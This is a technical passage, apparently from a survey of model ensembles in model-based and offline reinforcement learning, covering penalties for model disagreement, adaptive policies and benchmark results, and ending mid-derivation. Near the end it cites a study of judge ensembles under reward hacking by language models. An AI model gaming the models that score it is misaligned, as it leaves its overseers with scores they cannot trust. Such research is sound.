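In a separate experiment with a pendulum, limiting the Lipschitz constant to 100 made the value function too smooth to fit its targets, while very high limits let prediction errors grow. Limits between about 1,000 and 4,000 worked best. A second method, which limits the steepness of the value function everywhere, brought little improvement on the three hardest robot tasks.

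These results show that MBPO can work without an ensemble, but they do not fully establish why the ensemble helped. Adding uniform random noise to the walking robot's states improved performance only slightly over the plain single network. An ensemble's predictions vary most where its networks disagree, so where the noise occurs may matter as well as how much there is.

Shahid and Fleming provide further evidence for single models. Their method pairs one network with a second system that retrieves the network's errors from similar situations. When they replaced the ensemble in PETS with this method, it scored 7,170 on the half-cheetah, compared with 7,100 for the ensemble, and the two were within 2 points of each other on the other three tasks.

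The success of a single model in MBPO is less surprising because MBPO's ensemble already worked as one averaged model. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* replaced the ensemble with a single network and a smoother value function. It did not compare either version with a policy trained for average performance across persistent models, so it is unknown whether an ensemble used that way would do better. The paper also acknowledges that methods relying on disagreement between models would need a new way to estimate uncertainty, since a single network provides none to measure.

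## How does offline reinforcement learning use disagreement between models?

Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded data, so it can't test the policy in the real environment to find out whether it exploits the model's errors. Many methods with learned ensembles still plan on an averaged model, but they lower the reward or end the simulated run where the model looks unreliable. Under certain assumptions this gives a lower bound on the real return, and on standard benchmarks it has usually beaten planning without a penalty. However, disagreement between ensemble members is an imperfect guide to model error, and some failures that researchers blamed on model error have another cause.

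### Learning without further trials

An offline method learns only from existing data, so it cannot find and correct a model's errors by trying out a policy, as ME-TRPO normally does. A hospital, for example, may have years of treatment records but not want to test a partly trained policy on patients.

Imitating the recorded behaviour avoids the problem but limits the policy to that behaviour. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) instead let the policy try behaviour outside the data when the predicted gain is worth the risk. To quantify that risk, they derive a lower bound on the policy's real return.

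### From model error to a penalty

Let p be the real transition probabilities, p̄ those of the learned model, and V(s) the policy's real return from state s. Consider a run that follows the model for one step and the real system afterwards. Its expected return differs from a fully real run's only because the second state comes from p̄ instead of p. The difference is γ G(s, a), where

G(s, a) = Σₛ′ [ p̄(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a) ] V(s′).

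Following the model for one more step adds another such difference, discounted by a further γ. Adding them all up gives

V̄(π) − V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · γ G(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where V̄(π) is the policy's return in the model, V(π) is its real return, and the expectation is over runs in the model.

G depends on the unknown real system, but it has a limit. If rewards lie between 0 and R, V(s′) lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ). Let u(s, a) be an upper bound on the model's error, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that p̄ and p give to any event. Then G is at most u(s, a) R/(1 − γ), and

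V(π) ≥ E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ u(sₜ, aₜ) ) ], with λ = γR/(1 − γ).

The real return is therefore at least the model's return minus λ times the expected total error. A planner can maximise this lower bound with any ordinary method by subtracting λu from the reward at each step.

The same inequality holds for every system whose transition probabilities lie within u(s, a) of the model's, so the penalised return is a lower bound on the worst-case return over these systems. They form a rectangular uncertainty set, like those in robust Markov decision processes.

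Yu and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy's real return is at least that of any other policy π minus 2λ times the model error π would encounter. The factor is 2 because the model may underestimate π's return by up to λ times that error, and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. The policy that collected the data should encounter little model error, so the new policy should perform at least roughly as well as that one.

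However, the theoretical λ is too large to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1 it is 99, so an error of 0.01 cancels almost the whole reward for a step. The value of u is also unknown. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate u from the networks and choose λ by experiment, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Three predictions and their penalty

Suppose three models in an ensemble each predict the reward for a leap and for an ordinary step. The table shows the rewards after subtracting either the standard deviation of the predictions or their range, with λ = 1.

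| Action | Predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Range | Mean minus standard deviation | Mean minus range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 4, 5, 9 | 6 | 2.16 | 5 | 3.84 | 1 |
| Step | 4.4, 4.5, 4.6 | 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 4.42 | 4.3 |

Without a penalty, the policy leaps. It switches to the ordinary step once λ exceeds 0.72 if the penalty uses the standard deviation, or 0.31 if it uses the range, so a value of λ means little unless the reader knows which measure it multiplies.

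A penalised reward can also be lower than every member's prediction. Every member predicts that the leap will earn at least 4, but its penalised reward is 3.84 under one penalty and 1 under the other.

Each network in MOPO predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and reward, and the penalty is the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. This penalty does not measure disagreement between the networks. If three networks confidently predicted three different outcomes, MOPO would deduct very little from the reward.

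### Other ways to approximate a worst case

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. It trains four networks and finds the largest distance between any two of their predicted next states. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the state and action count as unknown, and the simulation moves to a "HALT" state that it never leaves and where the reward is −κ at every step. With κ set to the largest possible loss, this amounts to assuming that an unknown action leads to the worst possible future.

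This caution can make the pessimistic model's estimate of a good policy's return too low, especially if the policy takes an unknown action early. Kidambi and colleagues show that, apart from errors in the known region and the starting states, the estimate is too low by at most 2R/(1 − γ) times the mean of γᵀ, where rewards lie between −R and R and T is the time of the first unknown action. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 73R if that action comes after 100 steps and 1.3R if it comes after 500.

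Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty, unlike halting the run, lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a milder cut-off that ends the run with no further reward. This deters the policy only where continuing could be expected to bring positive reward. According to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), designers can also combine MOReL's pessimistic model with MOPO's penalties.

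*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) trains the model against the policy instead of using uncertainty estimates, which can be unreliable for neural networks. Training alternates between improving the policy in the current model and changing the model to lower the policy's return. The second update makes a next state less likely if it is better than expected and more likely if it is worse.

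The model must still fit the data. In the formal problem, its predictions may differ from those of the best-fitting model by an average squared distance of at most ξ over the recorded steps. Suppose that 99 per cent of the data concern one action and 1 per cent another, and that ξ = 0.0001. The adversary can then shift the predicted outcome probabilities by about 0.01 for the common action or by 0.1 for the rare one. For an action that never occurs in the data, it can change the predictions without limit.

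This limit is a shared budget, so the set of models is not rectangular. The formal worst case is a single model that stays the same throughout a run. RAMBO only approximates this worst case, because its model keeps changing during training. Rigter and colleagues report that RAMBO outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks and that the adversarial training was crucial.

A planner can also sample several ensemble members and use a low-ranked value, such as the second lowest of ten. The result can depend on whether it ranks rewards at every step or total rewards once per run. If one member predicts rewards of 10 and then 0, and another predicts 0 and then 10, taking the lower reward at each step gives a total of 0, while taking the lower total gives 10.

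| Method | Worst case it approximates | When the worst case is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Any transition within the estimated error of the model | Separately for each state and action |
| MOReL | The worst possible future after an unknown action | Separately for each state and action |
| RAMBO | The worst single model that fits the data well enough | Once for the whole run, in the formal problem |
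| Low-ranked value at each step | A pessimistic member | Afresh at every step |
| Low-ranked total | A pessimistic member | Once for the whole run |

### What the penalty weight does

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, interpret a reward penalty as "soft" robustness, in contrast to planning for the strict worst case. Bäuerle and Rieder's criterion, in which an opponent incurs a penalty for shifting the weights on the models, helps to explain this reading. If θ sets the size of that penalty, the value for large θ is approximately

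mean − variance/(2θ).

A penalty on the variance of the members' predictions, weighted by 1/(2θ), therefore approximates a soft worst case. In the example of the leap, θ = 5 gives an exact value of 5.58 and an approximate one of 5.53. As θ shrinks, the exact value falls towards 4, the lowest prediction, while the approximation keeps falling below it. A heavy penalty can therefore make the policy more cautious than planning for the worst member would.

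*Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) describes two extremes of the penalty. With no penalty, the planner relies fully on the learned model and is likely to exploit its errors. With an infinite penalty, the reward has no effect and the policy is optimised only to stay near the data. This amounts to imitation if an expert collected the data, but is of little use if the data came from random actions.

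Ni and colleagues use a choice between two slot machines to show how heavy penalties for model disagreement can make a policy miss a better option. The data cover only one machine, which pays out half the time. Disagreement in their ensemble is about ten times as large for the other machine, so a large enough penalty makes the policy play the familiar one for ever, however well the other pays. A policy that is allowed to learn while acting can try the unfamiliar machine first.

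### Benchmark results

The standard test for these methods is D4RL, a collection of datasets that includes recordings from three simulated robots (a half-cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker). For each robot, D4RL has data from an untrained policy ("random"), a partly trained one ("medium"), the whole training history up to a set level of performance ("mixed"), and a combination of expert and weaker behaviour ("medium-expert"). Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

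The table averages the published scores over the three robots. MBPO, the method from the previous section, has no penalty. CQL is a cautious method that doesn't learn a model. The first three columns of scores come from Yu and colleagues, and the last two from Kidambi and colleagues.

| Data | Imitation | MBPO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 14.6 | 20.2 | 38.8 | 17.7 |
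| Medium | 23.9 | 15.3 | 29.4 | 71.8 | 68.5 |
| Mixed | 20.5 | 39.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 42.5 |
| Medium-expert | 51.4 | 24.4 | 43.9 | 85.9 | 90.7 |
| All | 25.1 | 23.5 | 36.7 | 64.4 | 54.9 |

MOPO's penalty raised the average score 13 points above MBPO's, but it did not help on every dataset. On the hopper's medium-expert data, MOPO scored 24, MBPO 56 and imitation 112. MOPO's scores also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 38 on the half-cheetah's medium-expert data.

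MOReL outperforms MOPO, but the two methods also train their policies differently, so this does not show that halting is better than a gradual penalty. Kidambi and colleagues' comparison of MOReL with a version that has no halting state is more informative. That version's performance declined on several robots after a few hundred updates, whereas MOReL learned stably and its simulated return never greatly exceeded its real return.

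Yu and colleagues also tested tasks that require behaviour outside the recorded data. They recorded a half-cheetah learning to run, then changed the reward so that it had to jump as well. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO scored 4,017 on average and MBPO 2,971, while the best model-free method scored 1,070.

### Choosing a measure of disagreement

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well different measures track a model's real errors. In one test, they trained networks on one dataset and checked their predictions on data from other policies. In the other, they trained policies without a penalty, picked the five that exploited the model most, and replayed the steps they had taken in the model in the real simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and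 the true error, where 1 means both rank the steps in the same order.

| Measure | Half-cheetah: other data | Half-cheetah: exploited model | Hopper: other data | Hopper: exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the combined prediction | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
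| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Three of the measures perform similarly, and the other two are almost useless on the half-cheetah robot. There, even the three better measures are much weaker on the steps that matter most, where a policy is exploiting the model.

The best measure is the standard deviation of the averaged model. Its square is the mean of the members' predicted variances plus the variance of their predicted means, so it includes both randomness in the outcome and disagreement between the models. It would therefore penalise a well-understood but random outcome, such as a fair coin toss, as well as one the models disagree about. This drawback could not show up in these tests, because the simulated robots' dynamics are deterministic.

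The settings also mattered a great deal. Lu and colleagues improved on an earlier, tuned method by 43 per cent while using the same value of one setting for every task. Using longer simulated runs with larger penalties than was common usually improved results. Tuning several settings together raised performance further. But finding good settings normally means testing policies in the real system, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

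Lu and colleagues also found that good uncertainty measures can be low far from the data. That is reasonable if the networks generalise correctly, but the networks can also all make the same mistake. In *MOBODY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) study data with 200 recorded steps from a related system for each step from the target system. A model trained on this mixture mostly learns the related system. MOPO did much worse on such data than a method that represents the two systems separately.

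### Failures at the edge of the simulated runs

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests whether model error is the main problem by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. The penalties are then zero, since there is no model error. All of the methods failed completely on most of the tasks, though they should have improved if model error were the main problem.

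The paper's explanation is that short simulated runs leave some value estimates uncorrected. Suppose every run starts from a recorded state and lasts five steps. Some states are at least five steps from any recorded state, so they can appear only at the end of a run. Training uses the value function's estimate for these states to value the previous step, but no run continues from them to correct that estimate. If the estimate is too high, training steers the policy towards those states.

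If such a state's value is 100 too high and γ = 0.99, the error adds 95 to the return estimated five steps earlier. The same error at the end of a 500-step run would add less than 1 to the return estimated at the start.

This failure occurs when the planner searches for the best policy in the penalised model. MOPO's lower bound assumes that this search succeeds, so the failure does not contradict it. It also changes how to read the benchmark results, because even where the model is accurate, a penalty may help partly by keeping the policy away from states whose values training never corrects.

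Results from Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, are consistent with this explanation. NEUBAY drops the penalty and typically simulates 64 to 512 steps, using disagreement only to decide when to stop a run. Versions with short runs failed because they greatly overestimated values. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. Its policy also uses the history, so the results do not isolate the effect of longer runs.

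### Judging a whole simulated run

A run can drift into an impossible situation through a series of steps that each look plausible. In *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) therefore judge recent stretches of a run instead of single steps. A network converts each stretch into a list of numbers, and the method measures how far that list is from those of the most similar stretches in the data. If the distance is too large, the method stops the run and discards the latest step.

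On the half-cheetah, the error in simulated runs rose from about 0.03 to 0.14 over ten steps, while disagreement hardly changed. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.31 with this accumulated error, compared with 0.94 for the new measure. Lu and colleagues found higher correlations for disagreement, but they compared it with single-step errors.

Kim and Sreenath then trained policies on 100 recorded runs instead of the usual 1,000. On the half-cheetah, the new method raised the score from about 67 to 88, close to the 93 reached with the full data. On all three robots, it also did better than stopping runs by disagreement. Its runs lasted only four to six steps on average, far fewer than NEUBAY's. The two methods are hard to compare because Kim and Sreenath had less data and trained the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour.

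### Keeping both cautious and optimistic policies

The best penalty weight may depend on whether the real task differs from the one in the data. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies that train offline and then continue learning in the real system. In its initial experiments, the most cautious policy did best when the real task matched the data, and the most optimistic policy did best when the dynamics and rewards had changed.

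The paper's method, HiP3, therefore keeps a pool of policies. It treats predicted return and certainty as separate goals and looks for policies that cannot improve on one without losing on the other. Once real trials begin, it selects a policy from the pool at each step based on the current state and continues to train that policy.

Training one policy for each of several penalty weights would be simpler but could miss useful compromises. As with the earlier policies that returned (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the compromise policy may not be the best under any weighting of the two goals. HiP3 had the best average performance of the methods tested on both familiar and changed tasks. It needs real trials to choose between its policies, so it does not solve the problem of setting the penalty when such trials are impossible.

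### Finding equilibria from recorded games

Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to games with several players. They look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by switching. Regret here means the most that a player could gain by switching, so it is zero at an equilibrium.

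COffeE-PSRO trains an ensemble of models on recorded games and averages their predictions. It then repeatedly trains new strategies against the current ones, deducting a penalty proportional to the largest difference between any two models' predicted rewards. In experiments, penalising differences in predicted rewards worked better than penalising differences in predicted states.

An extra precaution is needed in games, because checking an equilibrium requires knowing what would happen if a player deviated from it. In some training games, the opponent therefore acts at random, and the new strategy is trained only to keep the game where the models in the ensemble agree. This favours strategies for which the results of other players' deviations are also predictable.

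To decide how often to use each strategy, the method scores simulated games with each member's rewards and estimates the worst-case regret. Suppose one member predicts a value of 6 for a player's current strategy and 9 for an alternative, while another predicts 4 and 3. Switching gains 1 on the average predictions. The worst-case estimate compares the alternative's highest value with the current strategy's lowest, which gives 9 − 4 = 5, but the regret is 3 under the first member's predictions and 0 under the second's. Like a rectangular worst case, the estimate can combine predictions from different members into a case that no single member predicts.

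Nguyen and Wellman tested the method on a bargaining game in which two players have up to ten rounds to divide a set of items. With 500 to 2,000 recorded games, it tended to find strategies with lower regret than the other offline methods they tried.

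## Can a policy that learns which model is right do better?

A policy that uses early results to work out which model is right can achieve a higher average reward than any policy that ignores them. The gain is large if those results would change the best action and arrive in time to act on them. However, finding the best such policy is very hard, and in tests approximate methods have often done only slightly better than simpler policies, or worse.

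### Trying once and then deciding

Planning one fixed policy for all the models and planning for their average are both limited because neither uses what happens during the task to tell the models apart.

In the earlier prize contest, the entrant had to choose at the start between a sure 0.7 and three attempts at a prize of 1. Every attempt succeeds in model A and fails in model B, and the two models are equally likely. Suppose the 0.7 is still available after a first failure, but not after a second. She can then try once and take the 0.7 if she fails. This is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 on average, and she never gets less than 0.7. She would do no better if she knew the right model in advance.

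A planner who uses the averaged model also enters, but she does not learn from the failure. Under the averaged model, each attempt still has a 50 per cent chance of success, so she values the two remaining attempts at 0.75 and turns down the 0.7. If B is right, she ends up with nothing, so her policy earns only 0.5 on average.

Evidence is useful only if it can change a decision. If the success chances are 0.6 and 0.4, a failure lowers the probability of A from 50 to 40 per cent. Two more attempts are then worth 0.72, which is more than the 0.7 she could take instead, so she should keep trying, as she would under the averaged model. Taking the 0.7 after one failure is better only if the chances are further apart than about 0.63 and 0.37.

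A Markov policy could also make this switch, because an entrant who reaches the second attempt without a prize must have failed the first. A policy needs the history when different pasts lead to the same state.

### Adding the belief to the state

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process includes the planner's current belief in the state. The belief b gives each model m a probability bₘ, which starts at the weight λₘ. When action a takes the system from s to s′, Bayes' rule changes the belief to

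b′ₘ = bₘ pₘ(s′ | s, a) / Σₙ bₙ pₙ(s′ | s, a).

Random rewards can provide evidence in the same way. The best achievable return from state s with belief b then satisfies

V(s, b) = max over a of { Σₘ bₘ rₘ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ [ Σₘ bₘ pₘ(s′ | s, a) ] V(s′, b′) }.

The sum in square brackets is the averaged model's transition probability, with the belief b as the weights. If the belief never changed, this would be the ordinary Bellman equation of the averaged model. Averaging is therefore correct for each step, provided the planner updates the weights before the next step.

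The value of the next step depends on b′, so the equation also accounts for what an action would reveal. The best policy may choose an action with a lower immediate reward because its result will improve later decisions.

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner cannot see the whole state. Here, the hidden part is which model is right. The paper proves that the best policy needs only the current state and the belief about which model is right, rather than the whole history. It also proves that the best Markov policy can perform far worse than the best adaptive one. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) places problems with several possible models between fully observable problems and POMDPs.

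Updating the belief is easy when the list of models is short, but planning with the belief is hard. A Markov policy needs one instruction for each state and time, whereas an adaptive policy may need one for every possible history. If each step has two possible outcomes, there are about 10¹⁵ histories after 50 steps. Steimle classes the adaptive problem as PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe such problems are harder than the NP-hard problem of finding the best Markov policy.

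### A loss that keeps growing

In some problems, every Markov policy falls further behind as the task goes on. Su and Petrik prove this with a two-model example, retold here as a shopkeeper choosing which of two products to stock in each round. The familiar product earns 2 in both models, while the new one earns nothing in model 1 and 3 in model 2. The shop then returns to the same state, whichever product she stocked.

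A Markov policy cannot use earlier results, so it has to fix in advance what to stock in each round. Let λ be the weight on model 1. Stocking the familiar product loses 1 if model 2 is right, or 1 − λ on average. Stocking the new product loses 2 if model 1 is right, or 2λ on average. The policy's average regret therefore grows by at least the smaller of these amounts every round.

An adaptive policy can stock the new product once and keep it only if it sells. It loses 2 if model 1 is right and nothing if model 2 is right, so its average regret never exceeds 2λ. With λ = 1/3 and 100 rounds, every Markov policy earns 200 on average, the adaptive policy earns 266, and a shopkeeper who knew the right model would earn 266.7.

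Regret is "sublinear" if the loss per round falls towards zero as the task gets longer. The theorem is that in some problems no Markov policy has sublinear regret. The inequality printed with the theorem does not express this claim, but the text and the proof do. The theorem measures regret against the best adaptive policy, whereas Su and Petrik's proof measures it against a planner who knows the right model. In this example the two benchmarks differ by at most 2λ in total, so the loss still grows with every round.

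A Markov policy could do just as well as the adaptive one here if the state also recorded the result of the first sale. Su and Petrik suggest studying policies with limited memory in future work.

### Tests on problems written out in full

Steimle found that adaptive policies gained little over Markov policies on random test problems. Most of them had only about four decisions, which leaves little time to learn which model is right and then use that knowledge. Evidence can also build up too slowly in longer problems, as in the earlier heart disease calculation.

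Su and Petrik compared CADP, their method for finding good Markov policies, with three methods that use the history:

- **MixTS** draws one model from the current belief at the start of each run and follows that model's best policy to the end. It updates the belief from the rewards, but the new belief affects only later runs.
- **QMDP** scores each action in each model as if the planner were about to learn which model is right, then weights the scores by the current belief.
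- **POMCP** simulates many possible futures from the current belief.

The table shows their mean returns next to CADP's results from the earlier comparison. A dash means the method did not finish within 900 minutes.

| Problem | CADP | MixTS | QMDP | POMCP | Right model known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swim | 204 | 167 | 190 | 58 | 210 |
| Population control | −361 | −1,761 | – | – | −168 |
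| Population control, small | −1,067 | −2,857 | – | – | −882 |
| Inventory | 323 | 327 | – | – | 332 |
| HIV (thousands) | 42 | −1 | 40 | 30 | 53 |

Only MixTS beat CADP, and only on the inventory problem. It led by 4 over 50 decisions and by 2 over 100, but the lead had disappeared by 150. QMDP and POMCP were also much slower than CADP. On river swim, QMDP took 712 minutes and POMCP took 68, compared with about 17 seconds for CADP.

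These results are evidence against the three methods but not against adaptation itself. Every Markov policy is an adaptive policy that ignores the history, so the best adaptive policy is at least as good as CADP's. The last column gives an upper bound on the improvement. Adaptation could add at most about 3 per cent to CADP's return on river swim and inventory, but up to about a quarter on the HIV problem.

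QMDP's weakness is that it assigns no value to gathering information. Suppose the shopkeeper gives the two models equal weight. QMDP values the familiar product at 2 and the new one at 1.5, so she stocks the familiar product every round and earns 200 over 100 rounds. If she tried the new product once and then stocked whichever was better, she would earn 249 on average. The trial is worthwhile if there are at least three rounds.

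### Training a policy to adapt quickly

When the models are neural networks, a program can train a policy to be easy to adjust instead of calculating a response to every history. Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues (2018) do this in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization* with a method called MB-MPO. It uses meta-learning, which trains a system on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. In MB-MPO, each task is to act well in one model in the ensemble.

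Let θ be the policy's parameters and Jₖ(θ) its return in model k. MB-MPO maximises

(1/K) Σₖ Jₖ(θ′ₖ), where θ′ₖ = θ + α ∇Jₖ(θ).

The policy takes one gradient step of size α to improve its return in model k, and only the return after that step counts. Suppose the best steering setting is +1 in one model and −1 in another, and the loss is the squared distance from the best setting. The best fixed setting is 0, which has a loss of 1 in both models. From there, a gradient step with α = 0.25 in either model halves the distance to that model's best setting, so the loss falls to 0.25.

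Each round of training has four stages:

1. Run the K adapted policies in the real system and add the results to the data.
2. Retrain the K networks, each on a different random part of the data.
3. Simulate the current policy in each network, and adapt a copy of it to that network.
4. Simulate the adapted copies, and change θ to raise their average return.

Each simulated run keeps the same network throughout, so the models are persistent. During adaptation, the policies changed most where the networks' predictions differed most. Clavera and colleagues describe ME-TRPO, which trains a single policy on the ensemble, as a limiting case of MB-MPO in which the policy does not adapt.

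Clavera and colleagues report that MB-MPO consistently outperformed earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of model-free methods. On a four-legged walking task, it needed only about two hours of experience, 10 to 100 times less than the model-free methods. Adaptation may not account for all of this gain. A policy adapted to one network tends to exploit that network's errors, so running it in the real system produces the data needed to correct them. In a separate experiment, they found that this way of collecting data itself improved performance.

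Unlike a Bayes-adaptive planner, MB-MPO optimises only the return earned after the gradient step and ignores the return earned while collecting the data for that step. This is reasonable for a robot that can practise first, but not for a policy that must adapt while treating a patient.

### Adapting within a single run

Ghosh and colleagues train policies on recorded data to adapt during a run. They illustrate the need for this with a room that has four doors, only one of them unlocked. A photograph shows which door to use, but the policy must learn to read such photographs from a limited set of examples. A fixed policy that misreads a photograph keeps pushing the same locked door. Making the policy more cautious does not help, because it still has no reason to try another door.

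Their method, APE-V, trains an ensemble of value functions instead of models. The policy receives the current state and a list of weights, one for each value function, and is trained on many different weightings. When the policy is deployed, the weights start equal. After each step, the method multiplies the weight of value function k by e^(−δₖ²), where δₖ is the gap between its estimate before the step and the reward plus its discounted estimate afterwards, then rescales the weights to sum to one. With two value functions whose gaps are 0 and 1 at each step, the weights move from 50–50 to 73–27 after one step and 88–12 after two.

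In the locked-door task, APE-V did better than cautious policies and policies that average the ensemble. It often succeeded even when only one member of the ensemble had classified the photograph correctly. It also learned to try nearby doors first, instead of always going to the most likely one. Applying the same weight updates to a policy trained without them also helped, but less.

The gains were smaller in a test with new mazes. APE-V solved 79 per cent of the new mazes after training on 1,000 others, compared with 75 per cent for both a cautious policy and one trained without an ensemble. The standard deviation across the four training runs was about 4 percentage points. With 200 training mazes, APE-V solved 31 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the cautious policy.

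On five of the D4RL robot datasets, APE-V averaged 81.1, against 80.0 for SAC-N, the cautious method it builds on. It did no better than SAC-N on data from random policies or on data that included expert behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement on D4RL relatively minor. They say this is because these datasets rarely leave several distinct hypotheses to choose between.

### Replacing the penalty with a belief over models

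Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, applies the Bayes-adaptive approach to learned models without a disagreement penalty. It trains 100 networks, picks one at the start of each simulated run and keeps it to the end. The policy isn't given the network's identity, but it has a memory that can cover the whole run. The value function also has a memory, so it can distinguish runs from different networks, which MBPO's value function cannot.

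The earlier example of two slot machines shows what such a policy can gain. Suppose the familiar machine pays 1 half the time, and the other pays 1 either 20 or 80 per cent of the time, with both rates equally likely. A cautious policy plays only the familiar machine and earns an average of 50 from 100 plays. Ten plays on the unfamiliar machine are almost always enough to identify it, so a policy that tries it first earns about 80 if it is good and 47 if it is bad, for an average of 63.5. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Ni and colleagues' slot-machine result in arguing that policies should treat unfamiliar actions as uncertain rather than bad.

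The next table compares average scores on robot tasks for NEUBAY and three altered versions, to show how much memory and the lack of a penalty contribute. It leaves out tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero. The penalty weights are 0.04 and 5.

| Tasks | NEUBAY | No memory | Light penalty | Heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12) | 80.1 | 75.8 | 79.8 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 66.8 | 61.5 | 42.5 |
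| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 34.1 |
| Ant in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 12.0 |

Memory raised the score by 4 to 6 points on two groups of tasks and lowered it slightly on a third. It made a large difference only in the mazes, where the robot earns a reward only for reaching its goal. The comparison somewhat favours NEUBAY, because Ni and colleagues chose most of the other settings to suit the full method. A large ensemble also helped. On the D4RL walking and running tasks, the average score fell to 71.6 with 20 networks and to 65.9 with five.

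Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, also replace the penalty with a probability distribution over models, but their policy does not adapt in use. Their method, PSPO, starts with ten equally weighted networks. It regularly recalculates their weights during training, giving more weight to networks whose predictions are consistent with the current value function:

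weight of model m ∝ e^(−βFₘ),

where Fₘ is the mean squared inconsistency and β sets how strongly it counts. The weights can become very uneven. On the half-cheetah, the ensemble was never equivalent to more than about two equally weighted networks.

PSPO redraws the network at every simulated step, so at any point in training it optimises for an averaged model, although the weights in that average change. The finished policy chooses actions using only the current state. PSPO scored an average of 91.2 across 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 88.2 for the best other method tested. Lin and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.029 for this difference, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

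PSPO deducts a penalty when the policy departs from the behaviour in the data, although Lin and colleagues call it "pessimism-free". Removing that penalty lowered the score on every dataset in their comparison, by 5 to 79 per cent. Keeping the networks' weights equal also lowered every score. The results show that a method can do well without penalising disagreement, but not that it can succeed without any caution, and they provide no evidence about adaptation.

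### When pessimism still wins

The best cautious method had a higher average than NEUBAY on all four groups of tasks. The scores were 83.6 against 80.1 on D4RL walking and running, 73.3 against 64.7 on NeoRL, 28.1 against 21.1 with the robot hand and 64.9 against 28.8 in the mazes. (The last two averages include the tasks on which NEUBAY scored nothing.)

NEUBAY's performance depended heavily on the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of poor behaviour, and on 5 of 7 datasets of better behaviour in a moderate range of situations. On datasets of reasonably good behaviour in a narrow range of situations, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. With such data, imitating the recorded behaviour is already a strong policy, and the networks have little basis for predicting what else might work.

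Adding a penalty to NEUBAY sometimes helped a lot, as on the hopper's medium data, where it raised the score from 54 to 106. But the best penalty weight differed between datasets, and Ni and colleagues chose their settings by testing policies in the real environment, as did the developers of competing methods.

Pessimism is also the better choice when the planner cannot accept losses while learning. With the slot machines, the adaptive policy earns 47 in the bad case, so a planner who cares only about the worst case prefers the certain average of 50. The difference is small because a bad play loses little and she can go back to the familiar machine. If one wrong action could destroy the robot or kill the patient, she might have no later decisions in which to use what she learned. Ni and colleagues therefore suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

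## What if all the models are wrong?

Every method described so far depends on its list of models. If all the models share an error, neither averaging them nor planning for the worst of them will correct it, and comparing them will not reveal it. These methods can also fail when one inaccurate model determines the policy, or when the policy exploits quirks of the few models it was trained on. Engineers can limit the influence of outlying models and test policies on models kept out of training, but detecting an error that every model shares requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

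### Shared errors

Suppose five networks learn to predict a car's stopping distance from records that include no icy roads. They have the same design and the same data, so they may all treat an icy road like a wet one. They would then all predict nearly the same distance, and it would be far too short.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of an ensemble's error its disagreement can show. They study "judges", models that score the answers of language models, but the algebra applies to any models that predict the same number. Let each of J models have an error c + uⱼ, where c is common to all of them and uⱼ is the model's own. If these parts are independent and have mean zero, then

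variance of the average prediction's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) Var(u),

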